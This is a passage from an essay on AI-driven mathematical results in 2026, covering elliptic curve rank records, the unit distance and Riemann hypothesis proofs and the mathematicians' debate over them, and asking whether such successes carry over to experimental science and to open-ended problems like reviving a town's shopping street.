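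The number of results is a poor guide to their importance, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes of AI's mathematics in general. Still, no set of specialised mathematical systems has come close to this range, and building a separate system for each of 4,000 problems would have been odd, since most people hoped to solve each one only once.

### The search for better curves

An *elliptic curve* is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. Simple geometry can produce new solutions from known ones. Roughly speaking, a curve's *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest, setting aside solutions that generate only finitely many others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have competed for decades to find curves of higher rank.

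Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record took 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. The prompt printed in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* contains a definition of the rank, a request for a curve with 30 independent solutions and instructions for submitting the answer. By October Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, a chip engineer who does number theory as a hobby, had found a curve of rank at least 32. According to the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026), that curve's rank is exactly 32 if two widely believed conjectures are true.

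Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, presents this race as evidence of AI's current limits. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves, all with the technique Elkies developed in 2006, which takes slices of a particular kind of surface. Li has since found several more surfaces that work. Nobody has found a way to settle whether ranks can grow without limit. The mathematician Lewis Combes, who helped find another rank-32 curve, sees no sign that any person or computer has an idea for how to do so.

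So people share this limit, and the race is weaker evidence about AI in particular than Quanta's headline suggests. It is better evidence for the sceptic's reply about identifying tasks. A person had the idea, which produced a task that computers could repeat billions of billions of times, and anyone can check a winning curve. A specialised search program suits such a task well. General models helped speed up the search and probably made it easier for people like Li to join.

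### Whether people could have done it

All these results are things that people had not done. That doesn't show that people could not have done them.

In principle, people could prove any theorem that AI can, however hard it is. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so someone with unlimited time could write out every possible string, shortest first, and check each one until they found a proof.

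On the practical reading, the best evidence is how many people tried, for how long and how close they got. By this standard, the unit distance result is the strongest. The combinatorialist Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. After 80 years of such attention, it is reasonable to think people would not have solved it soon, partly because most of these mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture and had little reason to look for a counterexample.

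The case is much weaker for Navier–Stokes. Two people had found the strategy without AI, and two others were getting close with its help. OpenAI's agents probably brought the answer forward by a few years at most.

Experts disagree about whether brute force could explain another result. In July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim in algebra about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls the discovery exactly what he would expect of AI, because there are far too many candidates for people to check but not for machines. If so, a specialised search program might have been enough. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample, which would mean the model needed some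 idea of where to look.

Many of the 372 groups of results may have stayed open because few people were working on them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier batch of problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. A decade without progress can mean that a problem is very hard, or that the few people who understand it are busy. If each of the 372 groups would have taken one mathematician two years, together they would have taken 744 years of work. Mathematicians could easily do that much if they dropped other things, but not in a few weeks, and in practice they couldn't work on all the problems at once.

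The net benefit is harder to judge, because mathematicians want to understand results as well as know that they are true. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists signed a letter warning that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have joined them. Tao wrote that the problem was solved "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

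But AI proofs can teach people something. In the companion paper on unit distances, Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes", because the proof showed how much number theory has to offer. Someone who needs a faster algorithm may also not care whether its proof is elegant. The letter is a strong argument for publishing AI's results more carefully, but a weaker argument for not wanting those results.

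### Where a computer can't check the answer

The mathematical problems above were open-ended only in their method. Erdős had stated the goal in 1946, and everyone agreed on what would count as a proof. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told AFP that AI still wasn't making the leaps that create new mathematics, as opposed to answering existing questions.

Mathematics is also unusual because computers can check its proofs. In November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* recounts that other people confirmed fairly quickly that the computer accepted the proof, even though it was 300,000 lines of Lean after shortening and mathematicians were only beginning to understand it. A person still has to check that the Lean statement is the one everybody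 meant, but that is a small job by comparison. The essay argues that AI will have less effect in fields that depend less on deduction and more on experiment. Physicists, for example, can't choose between two consistent theories without measuring something.

Much of research takes more than abstract reasoning, as a medical scientist's job shows. Epoch AI thinks that six of the job's 14 tasks need only abstract reasoning: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, helping health departments to set standards and advising other professionals. Only the first of these is among the job's five most important tasks. The other four are handling toxic materials safely, testing the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies, and preparing tissue samples.

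If all 14 tasks took equal time and AI did the six reasoning tasks instantly, the scientist would work at most 14/8, or 1.75, times as fast. The tasks surely don't take equal time, so this is only a rough estimate.

The count was also a judgement from 2025, and several of the other eight tasks don't obviously require manual work. Planning a study takes persistence and coordination, and AI agents are now better at both. A general system might plan the study and analyse the results while technicians prepared the samples. People would then do a smaller share of the work, but the study would still have to wait for cells to grow.

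Choosing better experiments is one way to reduce that delay, because a scientist who chooses well needs fewer. It would also help AI research, where the supply of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run. If a model learned as much from 10 experiments as its human colleagues did from 20, the laboratory would in effect have twice as many chips.

AI will probably learn good judgement in AI research before it does in hospitals or biology laboratories. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so a model can learn from thousands of them, and the results are numbers it can read directly. A mouse study may take a year and go wrong because somebody stored a sample at the wrong temperature. Better judgement would be worth more in such work, because each wasted experiment costs more, but it would also be harder to acquire. The public record of 2026 is much thinner for laboratory work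 than for mathematics. Even a drug that an AI designed perfectly would need years of testing in patients.

Other open-ended work is even less like mathematics. Suppose a town council wants to revive a shopping street where half the shops have closed. Residents disagree about whether they want shops, flats or a park, so the goal isn't settled. Nobody will know for five years whether the plan worked, and even then they won't know what would have happened without it. The council can't buy a specialised system for this, because each street is different and no one has a set of correct answers to train it on.

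Without a general system, the council would therefore rely on its own staff, perhaps with a traffic model and some mapping software. A general system could read every planning decision in the country, find six towns that had tried something similar and draft a plan for each option within hours. That would probably help, and few councils could pay people to do as much. But it couldn't settle what the residents want, and even if it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be little evidence that its plan for the street was good.
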